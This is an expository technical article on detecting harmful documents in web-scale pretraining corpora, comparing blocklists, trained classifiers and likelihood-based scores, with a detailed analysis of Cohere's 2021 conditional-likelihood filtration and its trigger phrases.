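# Detecting harmful documents in web-scale pretraining corpora: trained classifiers and likelihood-based scoring

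## The task, the two kinds of score and how their errors are measured

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted documents from the pretraining corpus, the first and largest body of text used to train a language model. Most of this text comes from the public web. A developer takes billions of crawled pages, strips out menus and markup, discards most of what remains, and trains a model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in the rest. Some of the crawled pages are hateful or pornographic, and a few contain knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Two families of methods can find these pages without a human reader: classifiers trained on labelled examples, and scores computed from the probabilities that a language model assigns to text.

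In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call filtering an effective mitigation against some undesired capabilities. They also list the difficulties of filtering large datasets: cost, filtering errors, damage to data quality, and the dependence of harmfulness on context.

### From a web crawl to a corpus

The Allen Institute for AI published the whole pipeline behind its Olmo 3 models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They first dropped pages whose web addresses contained banned words, which removed 0.9% of the pool. Simple rules on length, symbols and internal repetition removed most of the documents, and a language filter kept only English, leaving 38.7 billion. Removing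 exact and near duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then sorted the pages into 24 topics, and the developers decided how much of each topic to use, repeating the best pages up to seven times.

In that pipeline, the list of banned address words is the step aimed most directly at harmful pages. Other developers give safety its own stage. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) started with about 68 billion English documents, applied formatting rules, removed duplicates, and only then ran a safety stage with lists of some 13 million blocked domains and 36,289 blocked words, plus two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography. This left 2.22 trillion tokens, of which a later quality filter kept 1 trillion. Running the safety models after deduplication saves a good deal of money because they have fewer pages to score. In the Olmo 3 figures, deduplication removes three quarters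 of the pages that pass the rules.

The Olmo 3 pool holds 9.7 billion documents, too many for people to read or label by hand. At one minute per document, one person reading continuously would need more than 18,000 years. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) needed 36 annotators to label 240,000 tweets for *HateDay*, a dataset of hate speech on Twitter. The pool holds forty thousand times as many documents, most of them surely longer than a tweet.

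Even an automated classifier has to use compute sparingly to cover a web-scale corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a classifier with 8 billion parameters that would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours to run over the whole corpus. It was meant to find useful factual pages rather than harmful ones, but the compute required would be the same. The developers instead built a cascade, in which early filters let through nearly everything that might be relevant and the large classifier judges only what is left. The cascade kept about 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

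### Toxic, dangerous and merely topical text

Filters target two kinds of text that have little in common. One is toxic text, which is hateful, abusive or sexually explicit, and is harmful because of what it expresses. For instance, the annotators for *HateDay* marked a tweet as hateful if it promoted violence or attacked, abused or threatened people over a perceived characteristic such as race or gender, and as offensive if it only contained insults or swearing. Toxic text is often recognizable from its wording.

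Dangerous text gives a reader the means to do harm. The main concern is knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such text may be courteous and accurate, and it may be a research paper. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that might be better able to help with harmful biology because it was trained on virology papers. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that much of this knowledge is also dual-use, since generic scientific material can serve both malicious and legitimate users.

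Neither sort has a sharp boundary with topical documents, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting or enabling it, such as a newspaper report of an attack or a medical page on poisoning. For *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) had people check a filter's output, using two separate labels for topical pages. An encyclopedia entry on the history of racism in North America was labelled expository, and an educational site criticising racist practices was labelled counterspeech. White supremacist propaganda was labelled harmful. All three kinds of page will share many words, which is why topical pages cause so many of a detector's mistakes.

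In practice, a document is harmful if a given filter's written policy requires its removal, because there is no neutral line between these categories. Policies differ, so an error rate measured under one does not transfer to another.

### Blocklists, the baseline

The oldest filter removes any page that contains a word on a list. The builders of C4, a widely used English web corpus, used a list originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. This kind of filter takes very little compute, and anyone can inspect the list.

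*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list removed, grouped by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others held science, medicine and health, or legal and political documents. The researchers also checked by hand 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. The list removed 42% of documents that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

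Blocklists also miss harmful pages, which matters just as much as discarding harmless ones. Hateful and lewd pages can avoid every listed word, for example by using innuendo, and a blocklist lets all such pages through. A longer list catches more of them but also discards more medical and legal pages. Jin and colleagues chose a deliberately cautious word list and relied on their two classifiers to compensate. A word list is still useful as a first stage because it takes little compute, and any method that takes more should outperform it.

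### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier estimates $p(\text{harmful} \mid x)$, the probability that document $x$ is harmful given its text. Its developer collects and labels examples of harmful and harmless documents, then adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the probability it assigns to the correct labels. The classifiers in use differ by several orders of magnitude in the compute they require.

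*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which is among the classifiers that need the least compute. In training, fastText learns a vector, a short list of numbers, for each word and each n-gram (a run of two or more neighbouring words). To score a document, it averages the vectors of the document's words and n-grams and feeds the average to a linear classifier, which returns a probability for each label. Joulin and colleagues trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and it sorted half a million sentences into 312,000 classes in less than a minute. On their sentiment tests, it was often as accurate as the neural networks of the time.

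Averaging preserves word order only within n-grams, so a page that endorses a claim and a page that quotes it to refute it can end up with similar averages. A short harmful passage in a long harmless page barely changes the average. Ettinger and colleagues' topic classifier was a fastText model with 24 labels, including "Adult Content". On 20,000 held-out documents, 89.4% of the pages it labeled "Adult Content" belonged in that category, but it found only 57.5% of the pages that did.

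Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, process each word in the context of the others. A developer can fine-tune a small pretrained transformer by continuing its training on labelled examples. Jin and colleagues did this with BERT, an early transformer, using two datasets, neither of which was a random sample of the web. The toxicity labels came from a public competition on classifying online comments, with six kinds of toxicity merged into one. For pornography, they took 100,000 pages from known pornographic sites and another 100,000 from elsewhere, had an automated service check the labels, and ended up with 60,000 usable examples.

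The option that takes the most compute is to give a large language model the written policy in a prompt and have it judge each page. This needs no labelled examples, but the model's judgments depend on how well the policy describes the harm. Tonneau and colleagues found that fine-tuned detectors nearly always beat two prompted models at spotting hate speech. Both prompted models were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what the best current models can do.

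Because large models cost too much to run on every document, developers often use them to label a sample and then train smaller classifiers on the labels. In the *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* project, a large model labelled several hundred thousand documents, and the developers used them to train classifiers with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently, so detectors with the same score may remove different pages. The most consistent benchmark gains came from expanding the training corpus with the pages that the larger classifier scored above 0.8, which means that the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

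### Likelihood-based scores

A language model assigns a probability to any text by predicting it one token at a time. For a document $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, $\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(x)\right)$. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Text with low perplexity is easy for the model to predict and usually resembles its training data.

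The simplest score is perplexity under a single model. For *CCNet* (2019), Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues trained one such model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. They used 5-gram models, which predict each token from the four before it, and the KenLM package, which is fast enough for a crawl snapshot of some 3 billion pages. They then split each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity. Journalistic and well-written pages landed in the best third, but some valid text, such as conversational blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, landed in the worst. Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete any pages based on the score.

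Similarity to Wikipedia is a loose measure of quality and seems a poor guide to harm. A carefully written racist essay may well score better than a friendly chat about football, and weapons-related text in the style of a journal article would tend to pass. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, instead trained their model only on adult and harmful pages, so low perplexity indicates that a document resembles those pages.

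One trouble remains with any single model. Some text is predictable whatever the model's training data, such as boilerplate and stock phrases, and gets a low perplexity for reasons unrelated to harm. The remedy is to subtract. Take one model specialised in harmful text and one general model, and score a page by how much better the specialised one predicts it:

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harm}}(x) - \log p_{\text{general}}(x)\right].$$

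Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels out whatever makes a text easy to predict for both. The idea comes from Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, which didn't concern harm. They wanted news sentences that resembled the proceedings of the European Parliament, to train a better model of parliamentary speech. A model trained on the whole news archive had a perplexity of 135 on held-out proceedings. Choosing sentences by perplexity under a parliamentary model alone reduced this to 124, using 36% of the archive. Choosing by the difference between two models' scores reduced it to 101, using less than 7%. Chen and colleagues later built a version that detects harm, with a "canary" model specialised in CBRN text.

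The factor $1/T$ in the formula keeps the score from mostly reflecting sentence length. Moore and Lewis checked 1,000 sentences and found a correlation of −0.92 between the raw difference in log-probability and sentence length. After they divided the difference by length, the correlation was 0.04. Without that division, their method picked mostly very short sentences and did no better than chance.

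The remaining score is the log-likelihood of a chosen statement given the page, $\log p(\text{phrase} \mid \text{page})$, rather than the probability of the page itself. Ngo and colleagues write a short statement of the view they want to remove, append it to an excerpt from the page, and compute this score. If a hateful sentence is an unsurprising continuation, the page probably expresses something similar. The method needs one general model and a few written sentences, but no collection of harmful documents.

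### How the two families are related

In machine learning the two families go by the names discriminative and generative. *Latent-Variable Generative Models for Data-Efficient Text Classification* (2019) gives both definitions side by side. With $x$ for the document and $y$ for the label, a discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, a language model for each label, along with $p(y)$, how common each label is, and then picks the label with the largest product $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Bayes' rule connects the two. Writing $h$ for harmful and $\bar h$ for not harmful,

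$$\log\frac{p(h \mid x)}{p(\bar h \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x \mid h)}{p(x \mid \bar h)} + \log\frac{p(h)}{p(\bar h)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of harm, which a trained classifier estimates. The first term on the right is the log-likelihood ratio, which a pair of language models estimates. The last term, the log prior odds, depends only on how common harmful documents are. If 1% of documents are harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and their logarithm is about −4.6. A document must be 99 times as probable under the harmful model as under the harmless one to have a 50% chance of being harmful. If 0.1% are harmful, it must be 999 times as probable.

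A trained classifier's prior comes from the share of harmful pages in its training examples. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless pages gives a page a probability of 0.9. That means odds of 9 to 1, assuming half of all pages are harmful. In a corpus where 1% of pages are harmful, the odds for the same page are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A likelihood ratio doesn't include a prior, so the user has to supply one, usually through the threshold.

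Moore and Lewis's derivation contains the prior, but they could ignore it because they only wanted a better language model. They tried several cut-off points and kept the best. Someone removing harmful pages needs to know how many of the selected pages are harmful, which depends on the prior.

The phrase score fits the same scheme, less obviously. For a phrase $t$ and a page $d$, Bayes' rule gives

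$$\log p(t \mid d) - \log p(t) = \log p(d \mid t) - \log p(d).$$

For a fixed phrase $t$, $\log p(t)$ is the same for every page, so ranking pages by the likelihood of the phrase gives the same order as ranking them by a log-likelihood ratio between pages that the phrase would follow and pages in general. The phrase is an imperfect proxy for the label "harmful", because a page that quotes a hateful claim to rebut it may also make the claim a likely continuation.

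Trained classifiers and likelihood-based scores would agree on every page if their models were perfect and their data unlimited. In practice they differ because they need different data and make different errors. A generative model models everything in a document, including its subject and layout, so if the harmful examples are mostly about chemistry, it will also score ordinary chemistry pages as suspicious. A classifier can learn to ignore the subject, but only if its harmless examples include enough chemistry.

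Length also causes a problem, because the identity uses the total log-likelihood ratio, not the ratio per token. If the harm model has a small average advantage of 0.05 per token on a 1,000-token page, the total is 50, which multiplies the odds of harm by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. That figure is not credible, because a mismatch in topic or format recurs across tokens and the sum counts each recurrence as fresh evidence. Dividing by length makes the ranking usable, but the result is no longer a log-odds and can be interpreted only against a threshold set on labelled pages.

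### Precision, recall and the effect of rarity

With either kind of score, the developer sets a threshold and flags the documents beyond it for removal. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. Moving the threshold generally raises one and lowers the other. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision ($P$) and recall ($R$), $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only when both are high. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags, and prevalence is the share of the corpus that is harmful before filtering.

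Take a million documents, of which 1% are harmful, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not harmful | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 out of 58,500, or 15%. More than five in six of the removed pages were harmless. If only 0.1% of the documents are harmful, the detector finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 49,950 others, and precision falls to under 2%. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and prevalence $\pi$,

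$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When harm is rare, the second term of the denominator dominates, so the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. For half the flagged pages to be harmful, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% at 1% prevalence and 0.09% at 0.1% prevalence.

A filter with poor precision can still be usable. In the table, the developer loses 5% of the harmless pages, and a developer with trillions of tokens to spare may accept that loss. Losing a random 5% would matter little, but false positives tend to concentrate in documents on sensitive topics, and losing most of the pages on chemistry or sexual health would be more serious.

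Some developers accept low precision on purpose. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make models resist later tampering, used medical text as the knowledge to keep out. The researchers removed the highest-scoring documents until a fifth of the corpus's tokens were gone. On the test data, that cut caught 99% of the medical documents at a precision of 0.45. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus, and a model learns a subject quickly from even a few documents. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, but a developer worried about weapons would rather remove harmless documents than miss harmful ones.

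Comparisons between detectors also depend on the threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) set each classifier's threshold to mark exactly 20% of tokens, so any difference between the resulting models came from which tokens the classifier marked rather than how many.

Averaging results over the two classes, harmful and harmless, can also mislead. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) criticizes the fact that most studies had reported a micro-average, which pools all documents. If 1% of documents are harmful, a detector that never flags anything has a micro-averaged F1 of 0.99. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, is about 0.50, and its F1 for the harmful class is zero.

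### Why test scores shrink on real data

Test sets for harm detectors are nearly always enriched, meaning they hold a far higher share of harmful documents than any real corpus, because a random sample would contain too few for a reliable measurement. The detector in the table has a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92 on a test set that is half harmful. On the million documents, its F1 is only 0.26, even though its recall and false-positive rate are the same.

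The gap in prevalence can be much wider. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, hateful posts made up 0.16% of real tweets, compared with 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have 89% precision on those datasets and under 3% on the tweets.

Enriched sets differ from random samples in the documents they contain as well as in prevalence, and the formula above corrects only for prevalence. Tonneau and colleagues measured how much this matters by running the same detectors on three kinds of test. They used average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves; a random ranking scores about as much as the prevalence. The detectors averaged 87.2% on hand-built test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on a random sample of one day's tweets, of which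 0.7% were hateful. The best detector for each language or country never reached 50% precision and 50% recall together.

Rarity explains part of that fall. Much of the rest came from harmless posts that an enriched set tends to omit or under-represent. Offensive but not hateful tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country, and they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets. Other wrongly flagged tweets reported someone else's hateful remark. So the false-positive rate from a test set does not carry over to real data either. Recall also fails to carry over, because the groups that academic datasets concentrate on are often not the ones that real posts attack. Recall is also harder to check on a real corpus than the false-positive rate. In the table above, a reviewer would have to read about 940 unflagged pages to find one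 that the filter missed.

Web pages show the same effect. Jansen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on tweets and got macro F1 scores of around 0.9. When they ran two of these classifiers on a gigabyte of web text, the classifiers labelled about three quarters of it harmful. The ranking of detectors can also change. In Chen and colleagues' tests on synthetic documents, a large prompted model scored an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. But when they filtered a real pretraining corpus, adding the prompted model as a second check made the filter worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone.

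## Scoring pages by how likely a hateful sentence is to follow them: Cohere, 2021

Ngo and colleagues at Cohere, a Toronto company, built a working filter from the phrase score, which is the likelihood of a chosen statement given the page. They called the method conditional-likelihood filtration. People read pages only after the filter had run, to check what it had removed.

### From a phrase to a filter

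The method starts with a language model whose training data includes harmful text. A model trained on no racist rhetoric would give a racist sentence a low probability after any page, even a racist one. Ngo and colleagues therefore collected 366 GB of text from C4 and their own web scrapes, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all of it. They call this corpus unfiltered, although C4's builders had already removed every page containing a word on their blocklist.

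Next they wrote the statements to be scored, which they call trigger phrases. The published filter used four:

- "Social justice warriors hate the white race."
- "Antifa is anti-American."
- a claim that illegal immigrants are taking working-class jobs
- a claim that Black people are inferior to white people

The themes were racism, jingoism and hate speech. Ngo and colleagues chose them because news articles cover them heavily and web corpora contain a lot of news.

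To score a page, they took an excerpt from its beginning and appended one phrase. Memory limits forced them to cut the combined text to at most 384 tokens. The model then gave the log-likelihood of the phrase $t$ given the excerpt $d$. They repeated this for every phrase and kept the highest result:

$$s(d) = \max_{t}\, \log p(t \mid d).$$

Before applying this score, the Cohere researchers used a word blocklist to remove explicit content and racial slurs. They had edited the list so that it would not catch pages just for mentioning an identity, such as "Asian". They then removed every page with a score above −4.0, which left a corpus 3.7% smaller than the original.

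Ngo and colleagues do not say whether the score is a total over the phrase or an average per token. It is almost certainly an average, so the cut-off of −4.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 55. If the score were a total, −4.0 would mean a 1 in 55 chance that the page continues with exactly that sentence. One of the removed pages contains a newspaper's rules for reader comments, and it is implausible that 1 in 55 such pages would continue with "Antifa is anti-American."

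Using one threshold for several phrases makes the filter stricter on views whose phrases use common words. Such phrases are likelier to follow any page, which makes no difference when a developer ranks pages by a single phrase but matters when the score is a maximum over several. Suppose one phrase averages −4.5 on ordinary pages and another averages −6.0, and that a page expressing either view raises the score of the matching phrase by 1. The filter removes a page that matches the first phrase and scores −3.5, but keeps a page that matches the second and scores −5.0 on that phrase. Separate thresholds would fix this. Cohere's patent on the method, *System and method for filtering datasets using conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo and Frosst, 2026), claims a version with different thresholds for different types of hate speech.

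### The human labels

Eleven people from Cohere checked the results by labelling a sample of scored pages. Their definition of a harmful page covered identity-based hate speech, propaganda and misinformation, so it was broader than a policy against toxic language.

| Label | Pages to be removed | Pages to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Expository or counterspeech | 5.86% | 0.80% |
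| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

A page marked for removal was 14 times as likely to be harmful as a page marked to stay, so the score does help identify harmful pages. But precision was only 9.43%, meaning that about nine in ten pages marked for removal were not harmful under Cohere's policy.

Ngo and colleagues do not report recall. Their figures imply it, given the size of the group to be removed, but that size is unclear. They describe the high-scoring pages as the top 10% by likelihood, whereas the threshold they finally applied shrank the corpus by 3.7%. The following calculation is this reference's own and covers both readings. If the group to be removed makes up a share $b$ of the corpus, then

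$$\text{recall} = \frac{0.0943\,b}{0.0943\,b + 0.0066\,(1-b)}.$$

The same arithmetic gives the share of the other kinds of page that the filter would remove.

| | Group is the top 10% | Group is the 3.7% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful pages | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Recall | 61% | 35% |
| Expository and counterspeech pages removed | 45% | 22% |
| Harmless pages removed | 9.1% | 3.3% |

In a corpus of a million pages, the filter would remove 9,430 harmful pages and leave 5,940 under the first reading. Under the second, it would remove about 3,490 and leave about 6,360, so most of the harmful pages would remain.

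These numbers are rough because Ngo and colleagues don't say how many pages their evaluators read, and recall depends heavily on the 0.66%, which is hard to estimate. A sample of 1,000 kept pages would contain about seven harmful ones. If the true share were 0.33%, recall would be 76% on the first reading and 52% on the second. The 3.7% may also include pages that the blocklist removed, in which case the phrase score's recall would be below 35%.

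On either reading, the filter was about five to seven times as likely to remove an expository or counterspeech page as an ordinary harmless one. Ngo and colleagues hoped to keep expository and counterspeech pages by combining the phrase score with a narrower blocklist, but they acknowledge that the filter sometimes flags them.

### What the removed pages have in common

Ngo and colleagues published twelve excerpts from pages removed using the phrase "Antifa is anti-American." Seven are about American party politics, including a conservative website's welcome text, a news item about Donald Trump's complaints over German car exports, and a garbled T-shirt advertisement. Only one mentions Antifa. The other five include the newspaper's comment rules, a cartoonist's list of links, a post arguing against basing morals on religion, and an angry review of a documentary about a musician. Few of the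 twelve would count as harmful under Cohere's definition, though a post in which Trump claims to have won the 2020 election on legal votes probably would, as misinformation.

The excerpts are mostly informal and opinionated, and many are angry. They resemble the trigger phrase more in subject and tone than in what they assert. This is expected, because the probability of a sentence after a page depends on how well its topic, register and format suit the page, and not only on whether it agrees with the page's opinions. The comment rules express no political view, but reader comments usually follow such rules, and a blunt political remark is a typical reader comment.

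The excerpts may show the method doing worse than it usually does. All twelve score between −3.64 and −3.99, just above the cut-off, so pages with higher scores could be more clearly harmful. The phrase is also a political opinion rather than an attack on a race or religion, and a more hateful phrase might select more hateful pages. Still, 83% of the removed group was labelled harmless, so the excerpts don't look like rare errors.

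A developer could cancel much of the effect of subject and tone by also scoring a sentence that praises Antifa and using the difference between the two scores, just as subtracting a general model's score cancels generic predictability. Ngo and colleagues did not report trying this, but two related methods also compare two probabilities. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) append a question to a text, such as whether it contains a threat, and compare the probability of "Yes" with that of "No". The method in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (2022) instead compares the probability of the text itself after an instruction to write something toxic with its probability after an instruction to write something that isn't.

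### The comparison with Perspective API

The usual tool for measuring toxicity in 2021 was Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores how likely a text is to be toxic from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw defines toxic as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Ngo and colleagues ran it on their corpus and found that most of the pages their own filter removed scored below 0.5, so Perspective would have kept them. They conclude that the two methods pick out different parts of the data.

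This doesn't show that the phrase score finds harm that Perspective misses, because about nine tenths of the removed pages were harmless and a perfect detector would have kept them too. The two filters also flag very different numbers of pages. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective. If the share in Cohere's corpus was similar, Perspective could have flagged at most a sixth of the 3.7%, even if every page it flagged was among them.

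Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Polite propaganda is harmful under Cohere's policy but isn't toxic in Jigsaw's sense, while a football fan's foul-mouthed rant is toxic but not harmful. Perspective also has gaps. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and conclude that it systematically misses implicit hate speech, which a reader can recognize only with background knowledge. Trigger phrases might well help with such text. Perspective also suits web pages poorly, since Jigsaw built it for comments. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of an input, and *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) found that the ranking of long documents changed with how the researchers split them.

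Determining whether the phrase score or Perspective was the better filter would require labelling pages that one flagged and the other did not. Ngo and colleagues' evaluators labelled pages chosen by phrase score alone, so Perspective's precision and recall on this corpus are unknown.

### Models trained on the filtered data

Ngo and colleagues then trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the corpus and measured how toxic their output was. The measure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of text openings. In its standard form, as Welbl and colleagues describe it, a model writes 25 continuations of each opening, Perspective scores them, and the highest score for each opening is averaged across all openings. Ngo and colleagues scored 5,000 generations from each model. They also tested language modelling on two standard benchmarks, LAMBADA, in which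 a model predicts the last word of a passage, and the One Billion Word Benchmark, where lower perplexity is better.

| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% | 41.26 |
| Blocklist only | 0.88 | 62.19% | 46.68 |
| Blocklist and "social justice warriors" phrase | 0.75 | 69.13% | 44.18 |
| Blocklist and immigration phrase | 0.77 | 68.00% | 43.77 |
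| Blocklist and racial inferiority phrase | 0.83 | 67.10% | 43.77 |
| Blocklist and Antifa phrase | 0.84 | 68.82% | 43.05 |
| Blocklist and all four phrases | 0.78 | 67.54% | 43.49 |

Every phrase lowered maximum toxicity moderately compared with the blocklist alone. Even 0.75 is well above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, so all the models still produced some toxic text.

Developers who already have a trained model can get much of the benefit with less training. Ngo and colleagues took the model trained on blocklisted data and trained it for another 30,000 steps on the fully filtered data, compared with 360,000 steps for a model trained from scratch. Maximum toxicity fell from 0.88 to 0.80, but with the racial inferiority phrase alone, the extra training made no difference.

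Two patterns in the table suggest caution about small differences. At a given threshold, the filter with all four phrases removes every page that any single phrase would remove, yet two of the single-phrase filters gave lower toxicity. Models trained on the phrase-filtered corpora also scored five to seven percentage points higher on LAMBADA than the model trained on the full blocklisted corpus, even though the phrase-filtered corpora are all subsets of it. Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of the filtered text. That is possible, but the gain is large for removing a few percent of the pages. Chance differences between training runs could explain part of both patterns, but the results include only one figure per corpus and no measure of that variation.

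Ngo and colleagues also considered whether filtered models do worse on benchmarks because the benchmarks themselves contain hateful text, but their follow-up experiment counts against this explanation. In the One Billion Word test set, 2.3% of the examples include a blocklisted word, and some of those examples are plainly abusive. The researchers trained two smaller models, one on the unfiltered corpus and one on the blocklist-filtered corpus, and tested both with and without these examples. The filtered model's perplexity was 10% higher on the full test set (80.44 against 73.12) and still 10% higher without the examples (94.31 against 85.69).

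### Perspective as the judge

All the toxicity figures come from Perspective, a tool that Ngo and colleagues themselves criticize for demographic bias and a fixed definition of toxicity. But their use of it avoids one common problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that developers use Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model, so any error in the tool affects both steps and goes unnoticed. Welbl and colleagues did this in their filtering experiment, removing between 15% and 78% of C4 by Perspective score and then measuring the models with Perspective. Cohere's filter selected pages by a different method, so the fall in toxicity was not simply the result of filtering and grading with the same tool.

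Perspective measures rudeness, whereas the trigger phrases target political and racial views. A filter that removes angry political comments should make a model's output less rude, whether or not the model has learned fewer hateful views. Testing for those views would require people to read the output, or some measure of how readily each model produces the rhetoric in the phrases, and Ngo and colleagues report neither.

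Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective scores with human ratings across a range of methods for making models less toxic. On average, human ratings of toxicity fell when Perspective scores fell. But when the methods were applied strongly, raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained. So the direction of Cohere's result is probably right, but its size is less certain.

Nobody can now reproduce the exact figures, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 of its openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. A maximum toxicity of 0.78 from 2021 therefore can't be compared with a figure from later years. Rescoring the same models with Perspective will also be impossible after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset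 Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

### Where the method fails

Ngo and colleagues tried smaller scoring models, with 128 million and 355 million parameters, to save compute, but neither reliably picked out text related to the phrases. Schick and colleagues' yes-or-no question also worked better with larger models. Their smallest model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance at recognizing any of six kinds of toxic text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 72.7% accuracy, and one with 11 billion averaged 87.3%. The correct answers came from Perspective, and the test sentences were those with its highest and lowest scores, so these accuracies would be lower on ordinary text. Much larger models are common today, so the obstacle is now the compute needed to run one over every page.

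Phrases about politics also surfaced harmful text better than those about sexism or homophobia. Ngo and colleagues suspect that their corpus contained too much news from 2011 to 2020, which would have exposed the model to more political rhetoric than other kinds. They don't report recall for each kind of hate, but it is probably lower for sexist and homophobic pages than the overall 35% or 61%. The scoring model's training data limits how well it can detect a given kind of hate, and a developer who writes a new phrase has no guarantee that it will work.

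Recent events cause the same difficulty. A model has no information about a slogan or conspiracy theory that appeared after its training data was collected, so it will tend to give a phrase about it a low probability, even after a page that promotes it. Adding new phrases won't solve this without a newer model.

Ngo and colleagues tried to generate phrases automatically by searching for strings of words that provoke a model into harmful output. The search produced near-gibberish, and appending it to pages did not help identify harmful text, probably because strings that don't resemble natural language are improbable after any page. Developers therefore have to write phrases by hand and check the results by reading pages. Ngo and colleagues leave the question of what makes a good phrase to future work.

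Harm that begins late in a page is invisible to the filter, because the score depends only on the first 384 tokens.

Anyone can aim the filter at different views by writing new sentences, and Ngo and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could use it to remove opposing opinions from a training corpus. The removed pages suggest that this could also happen by accident. If a developer wrote all the sentences in the voice of one political camp, the filter would probably remove much of that camp's ordinary conversation.

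### Later uses

Cohere seems to have used the method, at least for its early models. Its *Data Statement* describes a filtered dataset of about 200 GB, for training models that write text, and an unfiltered one of about 3 TB, for models that customers use in tasks such as content moderation. The statement refers to a paper, very probably this one, as an example of Cohere's harm filters. The phrase filter removed less than 4% of the pages in 2021, so other steps must account for most of the difference in size. Cohere also says it designed its filters to retain counterspeech, but the 2021 labels suggest that the phrase score does this poorly.

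It is unclear whether Cohere still uses the method. The patent, dated May 2026, shows that the company thought the idea worth protecting, but companies patent many things they don't use. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) lists filtering for toxic and harmful content among the company's data preparation steps, but describes it too generally to identify the method.

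Most toxicity filters for pretraining data rely on lists of web addresses, lists of words or classifiers, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists one likelihood-based method among the common ones, but that method measures the perplexity of the page itself, not of a sentence that follows it.

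## A language model trained only on harmful pages: the OSCAR experiment, 2022, and its successors

Most perplexity filters use a model of clean text, usually Wikipedia, and discard the pages it predicts worst. Wenzek and colleagues, who built the best-known version, evaluated it on text quality rather than harm. Word vectors trained on the third of English pages closest to Wikipedia scored 77.9% on a standard analogy test, against 62.0% for those trained on the farthest third. Developers still filter this way. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic language model, describes removing the 5% of web text with the highest perplexity under a model of Modern Standard Arabic.

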